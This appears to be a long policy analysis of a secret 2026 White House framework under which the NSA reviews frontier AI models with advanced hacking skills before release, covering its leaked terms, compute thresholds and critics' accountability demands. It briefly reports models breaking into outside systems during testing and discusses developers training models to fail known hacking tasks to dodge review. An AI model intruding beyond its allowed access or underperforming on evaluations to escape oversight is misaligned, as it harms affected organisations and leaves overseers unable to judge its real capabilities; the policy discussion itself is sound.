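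Officials may have left the definition loose because they expected the NSA's classified benchmark to determine which models qualified. A loose definition also lasts longer than a fixed score, because the best models change every few months. In September, though, a source described the definition to Axios much less formally, saying the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

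On this account, the developer makes the first judgement. That probably works well enough for OpenAI and Anthropic, since officials had already intervened over their models in June, but a company without that experience has less basis for that judgement. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box".

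The executive order lets developers ask the government whether their models are covered. But five weeks after the briefing, Axios's sources said questions remained, including how to engage the government.

### The exemption for open models

The exemption for open models, which soon led to complaints about favouritism, is the best-supported leaked detail. Axios cited multiple sources for it, Dahlkamp and colleagues cited three people familiar with the policy, and Nolan and Mitchell also had sources. Some of these people may have talked to more than one outlet, but their accounts agree.

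Axios also reported that the framework contains an explicit statement that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. This is narrower than a full exemption because it doesn't cover the period before release, when the developer still controls the model's weights and could in principle give them to the government for testing. Nolan reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, or what that would mean in practice.

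A review before release could do more good for an open model than for a closed one, because once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards later or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June.

There are practical reasons for leaving open models out. Government testers can download an open model after its release and examine it without the developer's help. Nolan pointed out that the models Washington worries about most include open ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These Chinese companies seem unlikely to volunteer unreleased models to the NSA, whatever the framework allows.

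Dahlkamp and colleagues also wrote that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. If so, most open models would not have met the state-of-the-art condition anyway, and the exemption would matter only once an open model caught up. Campus Technology argued that the distinction between open and closed models could then become increasingly hard to defend.

According to Mitchell's sources, officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open models. Mitchell gave no timetable, and Axios's September report on the final text does not mention the extension.

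### Conditions during the review

The evidence for the storage and access rules is thinner, because Axios was the only outlet to report them from its own sources. It reported that the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who accessed it. Axios did not report whether the government or the developer would run this environment. Giving the government a copy of the weights would create a second place they could be stolen from, while keeping the model on the developer's servers might require officials to run classified tests on a private company's machines.

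Employees would have limited access to the model during the review, but Axios did not specify whose. Nolan took them to be the developer's own staff. That would be a serious restriction, because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work, and the developer could lose much of its access to its best model for up to a month. Nolan noted that many earlier proposals for governing AI had overlooked this internal use.

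The rule could also refer to government employees, which seems somewhat more likely. The executive order's clause on government access calls for protection against insider risk, and access logs serve the same purpose. The White House had reportedly agreed in July not to interfere with the companies' A/B tests, which would be hard to run on a model that a company's own staff could barely use.

Axios reported that officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review. This fits the executive order, which divides the work among three departments and lists several other officials to consult. The arrangement could help, since the NSA knows how foreign hackers operate and CISA works with the people who defend civilian networks. But a developer may have to satisfy several offices that want different things.

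The offices had not fully settled their roles either. In June, some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. After the August briefing, Campus Technology reported that the White House was still finalising what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, although an official had already called the framework complete. In September, Axios's sources said it was still undecided who would review the models or have access to them.

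At the briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Axios attributed this to people familiar with the discussions, so it may have been spoken advice and not part of the framework's text. Testing close to release is more accurate because an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, may lack some of the finished model's skills and safeguards. But officials may then find a serious problem when the developer already has a launch date and little time for repairs. By then the company may also have been using the model internally for weeks or months.

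### No process for reporting incidents publicly

An unreleased model can do harm during those months. In the summer of 2026, models from several leading AI companies broke into other organisations' systems during testing, and at least one of those models had not yet been released. A review just before launch would come too late to prevent such a breach.

On 9 September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents their models cause before release. The sources were describing the final text, not the July draft. They discussed only public reporting, so the framework may still ask companies to report such incidents to the government confidentially.

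The timing partly explains the gap. President Trump signed the executive order before the breaches came to light, and the order does not call for incident reporting. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, which left officials little time to add a reporting process before the 1 August deadline. They could still have added one later, especially if they expected the framework to change with the technology.

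Congress had not passed a law that defined an AI incident or specified who should investigate one and how long the investigation should take. Some states had laws, but Axios reported that these did not cover what happened at Hugging Face, and the industry had no formal process of its own. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, who may not make the reports public.

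The American public therefore relied heavily on companies to voluntarily disclose their own failures. In August, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, said that "we wouldn't know" if companies were building or testing potentially harmful capabilities. She added that outsiders could not judge the quality of the government's benchmarks either. The institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* excerpts the article containing her comments.

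### How the companies worked from memory

The participating companies could not easily check these details because officials had not let them copy the final text at the August briefing. Axios did not report whether the companies were allowed to take notes.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an advantage over the other companies because they had commented on the July draft and presumably kept a copy with their own edits. But the draft could also mislead them, since a lawyer may remember the July wording of a clause instead of the August wording. Some of the leaks could contain the same mistake.

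The arrangement also puts companies in a weak position in a disagreement. If a developer and an official remember the rule on employee access differently, only the official can look it up. Businesses that sign a confidentiality agreement normally each keep a copy, so the White House could have withheld the text from the public without creating this problem.

### One model from training to release

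Suppose an American developer has just finished training a closed model that is better at hacking than any on the market. The table follows the model to its public release. The "known" column lists the executive order's provisions, as printed in the Federal Register. The framework should match the order, but outsiders cannot confirm whether it does.

| Step | Known | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
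| The developer considers a review | Taking part is voluntary | The developer judges for itself whether it has a new frontier model | What counts as state of the art or a national security risk |
| It asks whether the model is covered | The framework must allow developers to ask | In September, companies were still unsure how to engage the government | How long an answer takes |
| The government decides | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials | Nothing specific | The benchmark tasks and the threshold |
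| The developer gives the government access | Terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply | The model should be close to public release | Whether the government takes a copy |
| Officials review the model | Access lasts up to 30 days | Secure storage, access logs, limited employee access and several offices | Which tests they run, and whether a change to the model restarts the review |
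| Officials finish their tests | They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Nothing specific | What happens if they find a serious danger |
| Trusted partners get the model | The developer and the government choose them together | No names | The criteria, the length of this stage and whether allied governments qualify |
| The developer releases the model to everyone | The order does not authorise a licensing requirement | Nothing specific | Whether the public will learn the test results |

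Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* pointed out that the order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If the partners are due to get the model on 1 December, a full 30-day review starts on 1 November. If the partners then have it for 13 days before the public does, as OpenAI's first customers did with GPT-5.6, the public release is on 14 December, 43 days after the government got the model.

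Axios's sources described a 30-day review before release but did not specify which release, so the framework may count the days differently from the order. This matters more if companies follow the advice to submit nearly finished models. The developer in the example would have a nearly finished product waiting for six weeks while its competitors kept working. It could shorten the wait by giving the government access later, but officials would then have less time to test the model. It is also unclear whether the 30 days include the time the NSA takes to decide if a model is covered.

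### Allied governments as trusted partners

On 3 August, Axios expected the framework to specify which trusted partners would get early access, but no names leaked. The executive order contains a hint in a different section, on strengthening American computer systems, where the president told Homeland Security to help certain organisations get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Federal Register text lists government bodies at every level and critical infrastructure operators, and gives small hospitals, banks and utilities as examples.

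These examples are all domestic, but the passage does not define trusted partners, and Axios could not find out in August whether an ally would qualify.

At least one ally already had access to advanced American models. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key cybersecurity safeguards turned off, according to Nolan. Ordinary customers do not normally get such access. The framework might leave these arrangements alone, or it might require US officials to approve the institute as a trusted partner. If approval were required, British testers could have to wait until the American review was over, and would have less time to warn British hospitals and banks about what a new model could do.

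### Models released after the framework

OpenAI's Astra seems to meet the leaked definition on almost any reading. Axios reported that OpenAI had released it by 9 September and that it was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol even though it was below that threshold.

Axios did not report whether OpenAI submitted Astra under the framework, how long officials had it, or whether trusted partners got it early. The White House official it quoted said only that work with industry on implementing the framework was continuing. This could mean officials were already reviewing models and improving the process as they went, or that they had not yet started.

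Responsibility for testing was still unsettled in November. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and described concerns about the centre's independence. The executive order does not give the centre a role by name, but the centre had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models over the summer. If it also tests models under the framework, the White House could influence the evaluations without the public knowing.

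## August 2026: five questions about accountability

The day after Axios reported that the framework would stay private, Tech Policy Press published an essay about it by Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant. Other critics had already objected to the secrecy, so De Mooy asked what a good review process would look like. She posed five questions about the framework, and her test was whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer them.

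She began by granting the government's main point, that it is reasonable in principle to review AI models before release. Models with advanced hacking skills are dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, and governments have reviewed such technologies before release for decades. In July, the Congressional Research Service had similarly compared AI models to the sensors, lasers and avionics that countries control under an international agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement.

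She worried that the review might be a "reservation of discretion" rather than a governance process. A governance process has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone who answers for them. Under discretion, the result depends on a company's relationships with officials and too often on politics. Even if the same officials ran the same tests on the same model, the two would differ in what the developer could know beforehand and do afterwards.

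The framework may well contain thresholds and deadlines even though it is secret. Rules that only the participants know still limit officials to some extent, because a company can object when an official breaks one, though here it would have to rely on memory. Even if the framework were published, it would fail De Mooy's test if it let officials decide everything case by case.

In *Locked Down*, an essay from the same week, Leicht took a more charitable view of the officials' motives. He counted the refusal to publish among several moves that were "neither Machiavellian nor malicious", and attributed such moves partly to "mad executive scrambles". He may be right, but De Mooy's objection still applies, because officials who improvise in good faith also leave companies guessing.

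### Which models are covered

De Mooy accepted that some technical details of the benchmark should be classified. She wanted the government to state the rest in unclassified form: the categories of capability that bring a model under review, the standard of evidence, and the process by which the NSA director decides. A developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will be covered.

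The executive order partly answers this by naming one category, advanced cyber capabilities, and listing the officials whom the NSA director must consult. It sets no standard of evidence, which matters because an AI model's performance varies between attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 3% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who runs it 100 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Officials could therefore judge the same model weak or dangerous, depending on whether they count its average or its best result.

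The leaked definition does not help a developer predict whether its model will count as state of the art. That depends on what competitors have released by the time the model is finished, which the developer can't know in the middle of training.

### The comparison with export controls

De Mooy's main evidence that the government could say more comes from export controls. She wrote that for decades the rules have included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government's methods of assessing the products have stayed classified.

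Encryption scrambles data with a key, a string of ones and zeros. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. For encryption that uses the same key to lock and unlock data, American rules put tighter controls on many products with keys longer than 56 bits. A manufacturer knows its product's key length, so it can look up its obligations without learning anything about how the NSA breaks codes.

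De Mooy wanted the "bit-length equivalent for AI", under which officials would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, such as automated hacking. They would also publish a screen based on computing power or capability, and update it over time. Their benchmarks for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, would stay classified.

The comparison is useful because it separates a rule from the test officials use to apply it, but it is weaker in other respects. A manufacturer chooses a key length, but a developer doesn't choose how good its model will be at hacking and finds out only by testing it. The thresholds also differ in how easily a company can cheat. If a manufacturer shortens its keys to stay under the limit, its product is easier to break, which is what the government wanted. If a developer trains a model to fail a known set of hacking tasks, the model may still be dangerous.

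This is a good reason to hide the tasks, but a description of the skill being tested is much harder to game. Officials could announce, for example, that they will review any model that can find an unknown flaw in a current web browser and write a working exploit without human help. Developers would then know roughly what would trigger a review, but not which browsers or flaws the testers used. OpenAI already describes categories of dangerous capabilities in its public safety policy, and it used them in June to explain where GPT-5.6 Sol stood.

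Publishing even a broad AI threshold might hint at which attacks the NSA finds hard to stop. In the 1990s, many cryptographers drew a similar conclusion, that the NSA could break 40-bit keys, because the US government readily approved exports of some products that used them. But a description as general as the browser example would probably give a foreign intelligence service little useful information.

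The export control system that De Mooy offers as a model is also less orderly in practice than her example suggests, and it allows a good deal of the discretion she objects to. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, as Howard Lutnick did to Anthropic in June, without any published threshold.

### Training compute as a screen

Training compute is the obvious candidate for a public AI threshold. It is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text, and then by six. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion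 tokens would take 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Governments have mostly used two thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, used 10²⁶. It would take 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about four months to perform that many operations, if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a 2025 US export rule also used 10²⁶, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy also cited California's SB 1047, but the governor vetoed that bill in 2024. California did enact SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶, according to the National Law Review.

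Compute has practical advantages as a threshold. Developers can measure it and know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so it resembles the key length in the encryption rules more closely than hacking skill does. It also requires expensive hardware. But De Mooy called compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can organise training to stay under a threshold, better algorithms let them do more with less compute, and relatively little work after the main training run can change what a model can do.

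One way to stay under a compute threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model's count may leave out the compute that went into the large one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists distillation among the methods that regulators often fail to count. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training, the initial run on huge amounts of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers now also rely heavily on later stages, such as training a model to reason through problems.

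California counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This answers part of De Mooy's objection, since a developer can't avoid the law just by moving its training to a later stage. It doesn't help when the later stage uses little compute. If teaching a model to hack takes 2% more compute, the count rises by 2%, however much better the model gets at hacking.

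No method of counting compute solves the problem of rising efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concluded that developers need several times less compute each year to reach the same capability, although the estimates range from about 1.1 times to 300 times. If the true figure is three, the compute needed for a given capability will fall from 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year to 10²⁶ next year, and below the EU's threshold about two years after that.

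In December 2026 Anthropic supplied strong evidence for this part of De Mooy's argument. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reported on *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quoted Kaplan's article as adding that many models used "considerably less". The same post relayed a clarification that the figure includes training after the main run, so these models would stay below the threshold even under California's broader way of counting.

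Anthropic seems to have expected something different. In March 2025 it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note that Willison (2025) published.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, pointed out that Mythos and Fable could be exceptions because they could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, the old American threshold would have covered the two models that the government took offline in June but missed other models at the frontier. California's law reduces this problem slightly by regulating developers as well as models. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training one model above the threshold.

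A lower threshold would cover more of the important models, but also many unimportant ones. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. David Sacks said on 30 November that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers, because leading models used about 100 times more, or roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Kaplan's article showed that most 2026 Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks's concern about small companies is still valid, but a threshold far above 10²⁵ would exempt some of the world's best models.

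The extra models matter less if the threshold is only a screen. A model above the line would get a quick hacking test, and only those that did well would go on to a full review. Flagging a safe model would delay its developer by perhaps a few days, but missing a dangerous one could allow its release without any review. This is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first test quick.

Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that AI companies use loss, among other measurements, to set common limits on their models. Loss has an advantage over compute because a better algorithm lowers loss even if compute stays the same. But Kaplan noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which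 models learn to write code and solve problems. A screen based on loss alone could therefore miss a model that learned most of its hacking skills in that stage.

Researchers had warned about relying on compute alone well before De Mooy did. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update their thresholds and add other metrics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. De Mooy wanted officials to combine any compute screen with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for significant changes after training. They would also consider how widely people would use the model, whether its weights would be open, and incident reports.

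California may come to rely less on the threshold. In November its governor released recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

None of the leaks about the federal framework mentions compute. If the final text sets no compute threshold, developers will have no number to check their plans against.

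### How long a review lasts

The executive order allows a review of "up to 30 days", but De Mooy thought the release of GPT-5.6 had shown that companies don't know when the review period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when the time runs out.

She proposed a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model by default. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name the law that allowed them to and give their reasons. Every review would end in one of five ways. The developer could go ahead, go ahead with conditions, release the model to a limited group, wait for a set period while officials gathered more evidence, or face a restriction under a named law. Officials would explain each decision in writing, citing published standards.

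The order, as published in the Federal Register, already comes close to release by default. It has no provision for extending the 30 days, and a developer that has volunteered for a review remains free to release its model. Even so, OpenAI waited in July for what it called a green light, although a White House official said the company needed no permission. An explicit default would let a company release its model on day 31 without worrying that it was defying the government.

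One reasonable objection to a default of this kind is that an understaffed agency would let some models through unexamined. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that developers could release their models if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up, and the same would be true here. Neil Chilson observed six new models in three months in the spring. At that rate, officials who took 30 days to review each model would have two under review at any time, on average, and more when several companies released models in the same week.

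Without a deadline, however, developers have to wait when the government is short of staff, and companies will leave a voluntary scheme that keeps them waiting. One of the outcomes De Mooy lists, a limited delay for more evidence, offers a compromise. She didn't suggest how long that delay could last or how often officials could repeat it, and both would need a limit for the default to have much effect.

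The leaks don't settle any of this, since no outlet has reported what the framework provides for when the 30 days end.

### Who gets early access

De Mooy thought the list of approved organisations was the least examined part of the process and potentially the most consequential. She called it "an industrial policy without accountability", because officials were using unpublished criteria to decide which companies got a valuable product first. She expected that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups would never be able to negotiate for a place.

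If two regional banks use the same software but only one is a trusted partner, that bank can have the model search its systems for flaws weeks before criminals can do the same. The other bank may be attacked before it has repaired any flaws. It might accept this if the partner had qualified by meeting a public standard, such as having enough staff to repair the flaws it finds. At present, it can't tell whether it failed to qualify or nobody considered it.

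The order gives secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure as the purposes of early access. These are too broad to work as criteria, since a hospital, a software company and a university laboratory could each claim to serve them. The leaks contain no criteria either.

De Mooy asked for published criteria but didn't draft any. A policy proposal featured in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* also calls for published criteria for trusted partners under the order, and for independent assessment of the models.

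### How a developer could contest a decision

A developer can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand. De Mooy therefore wanted the government to give the developer a written account of its evidence, its reasoning and the standard it applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. De Mooy also wanted the developer to be told what it could do to get a restriction lifted, and to be able to appeal to a different government authority.

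De Mooy wanted someone other than the officials who made the decision to review it, but the order does not provide for this. Section 5 rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government, and the leaks do not mention an appeal. Companies can presumably still complain to the officials themselves.

She described these as minimum rights that companies have in every other regulated field, including medicines, aviation and export controls. This slightly overstates exporters' rights. When the Commerce Department plans to deny a licence application, it normally gives the company its reasons and a chance to respond, and the company can appeal within the department. But Congress has exempted most of the department's export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for court review. Even so, exporters have more procedural rights than developers do under the order.

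Officials can restrict a model even though the scheme is voluntary. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to do this, and its export-control chief later reminded companies that it could do so again. A developer that ignores an unfavourable review might therefore face a binding order, possibly based on evidence it has never seen. The government could argue that a voluntary scheme doesn't need appeals because developers can ignore decisions they disagree with, but this possibility makes that argument less convincing.

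A decision can also hurt organizations that have no part in the review. Universities, hospitals and banks build services on frontier models, and De Mooy pointed out that the June shutdown showed them that the government could cut off an essential supplier without warning. An appeal by the developer might eventually restore the service, and in the meantime a customer that knew the grounds for the restriction could at least judge whether to wait or switch suppliers.

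### What the public learns

De Mooy wanted yearly statistics on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She also wanted an unclassified summary for Congress and prompt public notice, with a reason, whenever a review led to a restriction. She did not ask the government to publish its technical findings. In her view, classification should protect particular findings and not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

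The Office of the Director of National Intelligence offers a precedent from a more secretive field. It publishes yearly figures on the government's use of national security surveillance powers without naming the targets. Similar figures on AI reviews would be harder to keep anonymous because there are so few reviews. If officials reviewed four models in a year and restricted one, people in the industry could probably work out whose it was. Publishing the figures after the models were released would protect companies' launch plans, but not their reputations.

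She also wanted consequences for officials who failed to report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and publish a log of any waivers or extensions. If the failures continued, the scheme would expire unless Congress renewed it. The White House could write most of this into the framework itself, but a statute would be more secure because a president could remove the rules from the framework.

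The order does not require public reporting, and according to leaks, the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

This matters for public trust because passing a review is useful evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. If officials catch 80% of the dangerous models and pass all the safe ones, about 2% of the models that pass are dangerous. If they pass every model, 10% are. Outsiders would find these two reviews hard to tell apart, especially in the first year, when there are few cases to judge by. Publishing the standards and results would help.

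The problem would grow if companies began to advertise their reviews. An executive order can't force developers to hand over their models without a law behind it, so De Mooy suggested that the government could encourage developers to take part by letting them say a model had completed the 30-day review. Customers would probably take this to mean the model was safe, without knowing what officials had tested.

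OpenAI, one of the companies at the August briefing, has argued for openness in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. The document states that governments, researchers, businesses and the public need reliable information about how companies develop and evaluate frontier AI, and that transparency "creates accountability". OpenAI could support that position and still accept the White House's terms, since refusing them would have meant missing the briefing.

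### A safety test or a head start

In a column for Semafor, Reed Albergotti agreed with the critics that the secrecy was bad for confidence. He wrote that the government doesn't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, and that keeping the whole process private did not suggest that officials could evaluate models well. But he thought the critics were wrong to fear that the government was hiding a real safety test, because it didn't have one yet.

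He compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which let people fly but often killed them. Making flying safe took decades of regulation and engineering. Researchers still don't know exactly how large language models work or whether anyone can fully control them, and private companies know far more about AI safety than the government does. Few people expect a 30-day review to certify a model as safe. Albergotti thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, for attack as well as defence, and a state would want to keep that private anyway.

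He is probably right about the state of the science, and the leaks support him. According to Axios, the framework's definition of a frontier model is too vague to serve as a technical standard. If there is no mature test, the White House also has less to lose by publishing the procedure. Outside experts could point out its weaknesses, and companies could comment on the final wording.

The history of aviation favours openness more than Albergotti's column suggests. In the Air Commerce Act of 1926, Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate the causes of civil air accidents and make them public. Engineers and airlines could then learn from one another's crashes. Albergotti wrote that safety evaluations depend on knowledge from past mistakes, which is an argument for sharing that knowledge. He added that people who fear losing control of AI altogether can't accept this way of learning,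 because they think the first serious mistake could leave no chance to learn from it.

His point about the head start is a stronger argument for secrecy, but it applies to only part of what the White House withheld. An intelligence agency that learns about a new kind of attack has good reason to keep the details secret. It doesn't need to hide how long a review takes or how a developer can appeal. If officials plan to use the models for attacks, companies also have more reason to ask about the rules. A developer might want to know whether the NSA will report the flaws it finds with a borrowed model or keep some for its own operations.

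The White House published rules on almost the same subject in November 2017, when it released an unclassified charter explaining how the government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. The charter lists the agencies that take part and the factors they weigh, sets out a procedure for disputes between them, and gives the NSA an administrative role. The flaws and most individual decisions stay secret.

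### Which answers officials could publish

Most of what De Mooy asked for would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests a model.

| Question | Officials could publish | They would have reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | A description of the dangerous capabilities, and any compute screen | The test tasks, individual scores and perhaps the exact threshold |
| How long a review lasts | The start of the clock, the maximum and what happens at the end | Almost nothing |
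| Who gets early access | The eligibility criteria and how to apply | The names of partners that have not yet repaired their systems |
| How to contest a decision | The route of appeal, the deadlines and the standard of review | Evidence about particular flaws |
| What the public learns | Yearly totals, durations and outcomes | Technical findings and companies' launch plans |

The definition of a covered model is the hardest part to disclose, because explaining the rule comes closest to revealing the test. If officials described the capabilities in too much detail, developers might train their models to stay just short of them. But a vague definition would leave companies as unsure as they are now about which models are covered. Officials could publish a general description and give developers a more precise one in confidence.

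The names of trusted partners are also a difficult case, because hackers could use a list of them to find organisations that have access to a powerful unreleased model and might be easier to break into than the developer. The Congressional Research Service raised a related concern that the government's own store of model details and threat data could attract attackers. Officials could address the risk to partners by publishing only their number and types at first, and their names after the model's general release.

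### Systems of interacting agents

Even a framework that answered all five questions would still review one model at a time. De Mooy argued that the capabilities that matter increasingly come from models working together. Developers now connect many agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. These agents divide up tasks, share memory and use each other's results. They can also shape the data developers use to train the next generation of models.

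Suppose a company builds a security service from three models. One reads code and lists possible flaws, another writes programs to exploit them, and the third runs those programs and reports which ones worked. Each model might score below the government's threshold because it is good at only one part of the job, but together they could break into systems that none of them could enter alone. Their abilities also depend on what the company connects them to, so the same three models are much more dangerous with internet access and a set of stolen passwords.

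De Mooy wanted officials to eventually assess the whole system, including which tools and data the agents can reach, how permissions pass between agents, and how one agent's failure could spread. She would hold accountable both whoever assembles and runs the system and the developer of the underlying models. She expected the framework only to acknowledge the problem, not to solve it.

A review before release would have difficulty covering this. Thousands of customers may build systems from a model after it comes out, and they keep changing them, so officials could never examine each one. Officials could instead test a new model in a few typical teams, with the tools customers are likely to give it, and ask its developer to watch for dangerous combinations later. Section 3 of the order, which covers the reviews, refers only to models, and the leaked definition also concerns a single closed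 model. If a customer combined that model with open ones, the reported exemption would leave the other parts of the system outside the framework.

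## August to October 2026: objections about favouritism and unofficial licensing

De Mooy asked what a good review would look like, but most other critics were more worried about who gains from a secret one. Some thought the secrecy favoured the companies that had seen the rules. Others thought it let officials do favours and settle scores, or that the supposedly voluntary review had become a licence to release a model. Critics often combined these complaints, though the evidence for each is very different.

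### An advantage for companies that have read the rules

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* compared the policy to a race in which only some competitors know the rules. It credited officials with good intentions but predicted that the decision would slow competition and damage trust. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) made a similar case on 9 September, while campaigners were asking the White House to publish the text. Stan cited a Semafor report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations.

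The advantage would come mostly from planning. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models on the same day. One attended the August briefing and already has storage and access logs that meet the government's terms. The other needs three weeks to learn the terms and comply with them. If both models then go through a 30-day review, the second comes out three weeks after the first, for reasons unrelated to its safety. At the pace Neil Chilson observed in the spring, about one new model every two weeks, another competitor could easily release something better in the meantime.

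The companies that saw the draft could also influence it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google persuaded the White House to leave their A/B tests alone. This is the only one of their edits that has leaked, and it would help any developer that tests its products in the same way, so it is not evidence that the three companies wrote rules against their competitors, though their other edits could be. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that there was "no visibility" into which companies and organisations were helping to shape the framework.

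The advantage may be fairly small. The companies at the briefing could not keep a copy of the text, and reporters have since published the main points. Axios' sources also expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. A start-up that builds a legal research tool on an OpenAI model, for example, has nothing to submit. The developers with the most to lose are those close to the frontier that keep their weights private and were not invited, and the news reports do not name any. Forlini reported that a number of smaller companies attended, though "smaller" could mean smaller than Google.

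However, the argument about scope covers only developers. A small security company that trains no models can still lose business if a larger competitor becomes a trusted partner, because the competitor can offer to search customers' systems with the newest model weeks earlier. Such companies far outnumber frontier developers, and they cannot look up how to apply to become trusted partners.

It is less clear whether developers of open models gain or lose, and Nolan reported both views. Being exempt from review could help these companies catch up with the leaders, but it could also lead customers to prefer closed models that they regard as "government-approved". The first effect is probably larger for now, because avoiding a delay of up to 30 days is a definite benefit, while the government offers no public seal of approval. That could change if closed-model developers began advertising their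 reviews to cautious buyers such as banks.

The largest companies did not all want the same rules either. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions that might make those two companies' lead permanent. The executives worked out a case for open models in private texts and calls. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, also had staff at the August briefing, according to Axios. So officials did not exclude open-model developers entirely, and if lobbying shaped the exemption, it helped some large companies against others.

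Semafor reported that some in the industry feared companies outside the briefing would not volunteer their models. If they don't, the government also loses, because officials will learn least about the developers they already know least about.

A list of who saw the framework, and when, would make it much easier to tell how much the secrecy favours the briefed companies. Researchers could compare how long briefed and unbriefed companies took to release a finished model publicly, and how often each group volunteered for a review. The government has published neither the list nor the number of submissions. The secrecy very likely gives the briefed companies some advantage, but on present evidence that advantage could be anything from a few days' head start to one large enough to keep a competitor out of the market.

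### Rewards and punishments that outsiders cannot see

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute was mainly concerned with trust. Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that an evaluation is meant to provide a second opinion on a developer's claim that its model is safe. If something later goes wrong, that second opinion helps a business using the model judge whether it made a mistake in its own set-up or ran into a problem nobody could have foreseen. If the process is secret, the business has to take the word of the White House and the developer.

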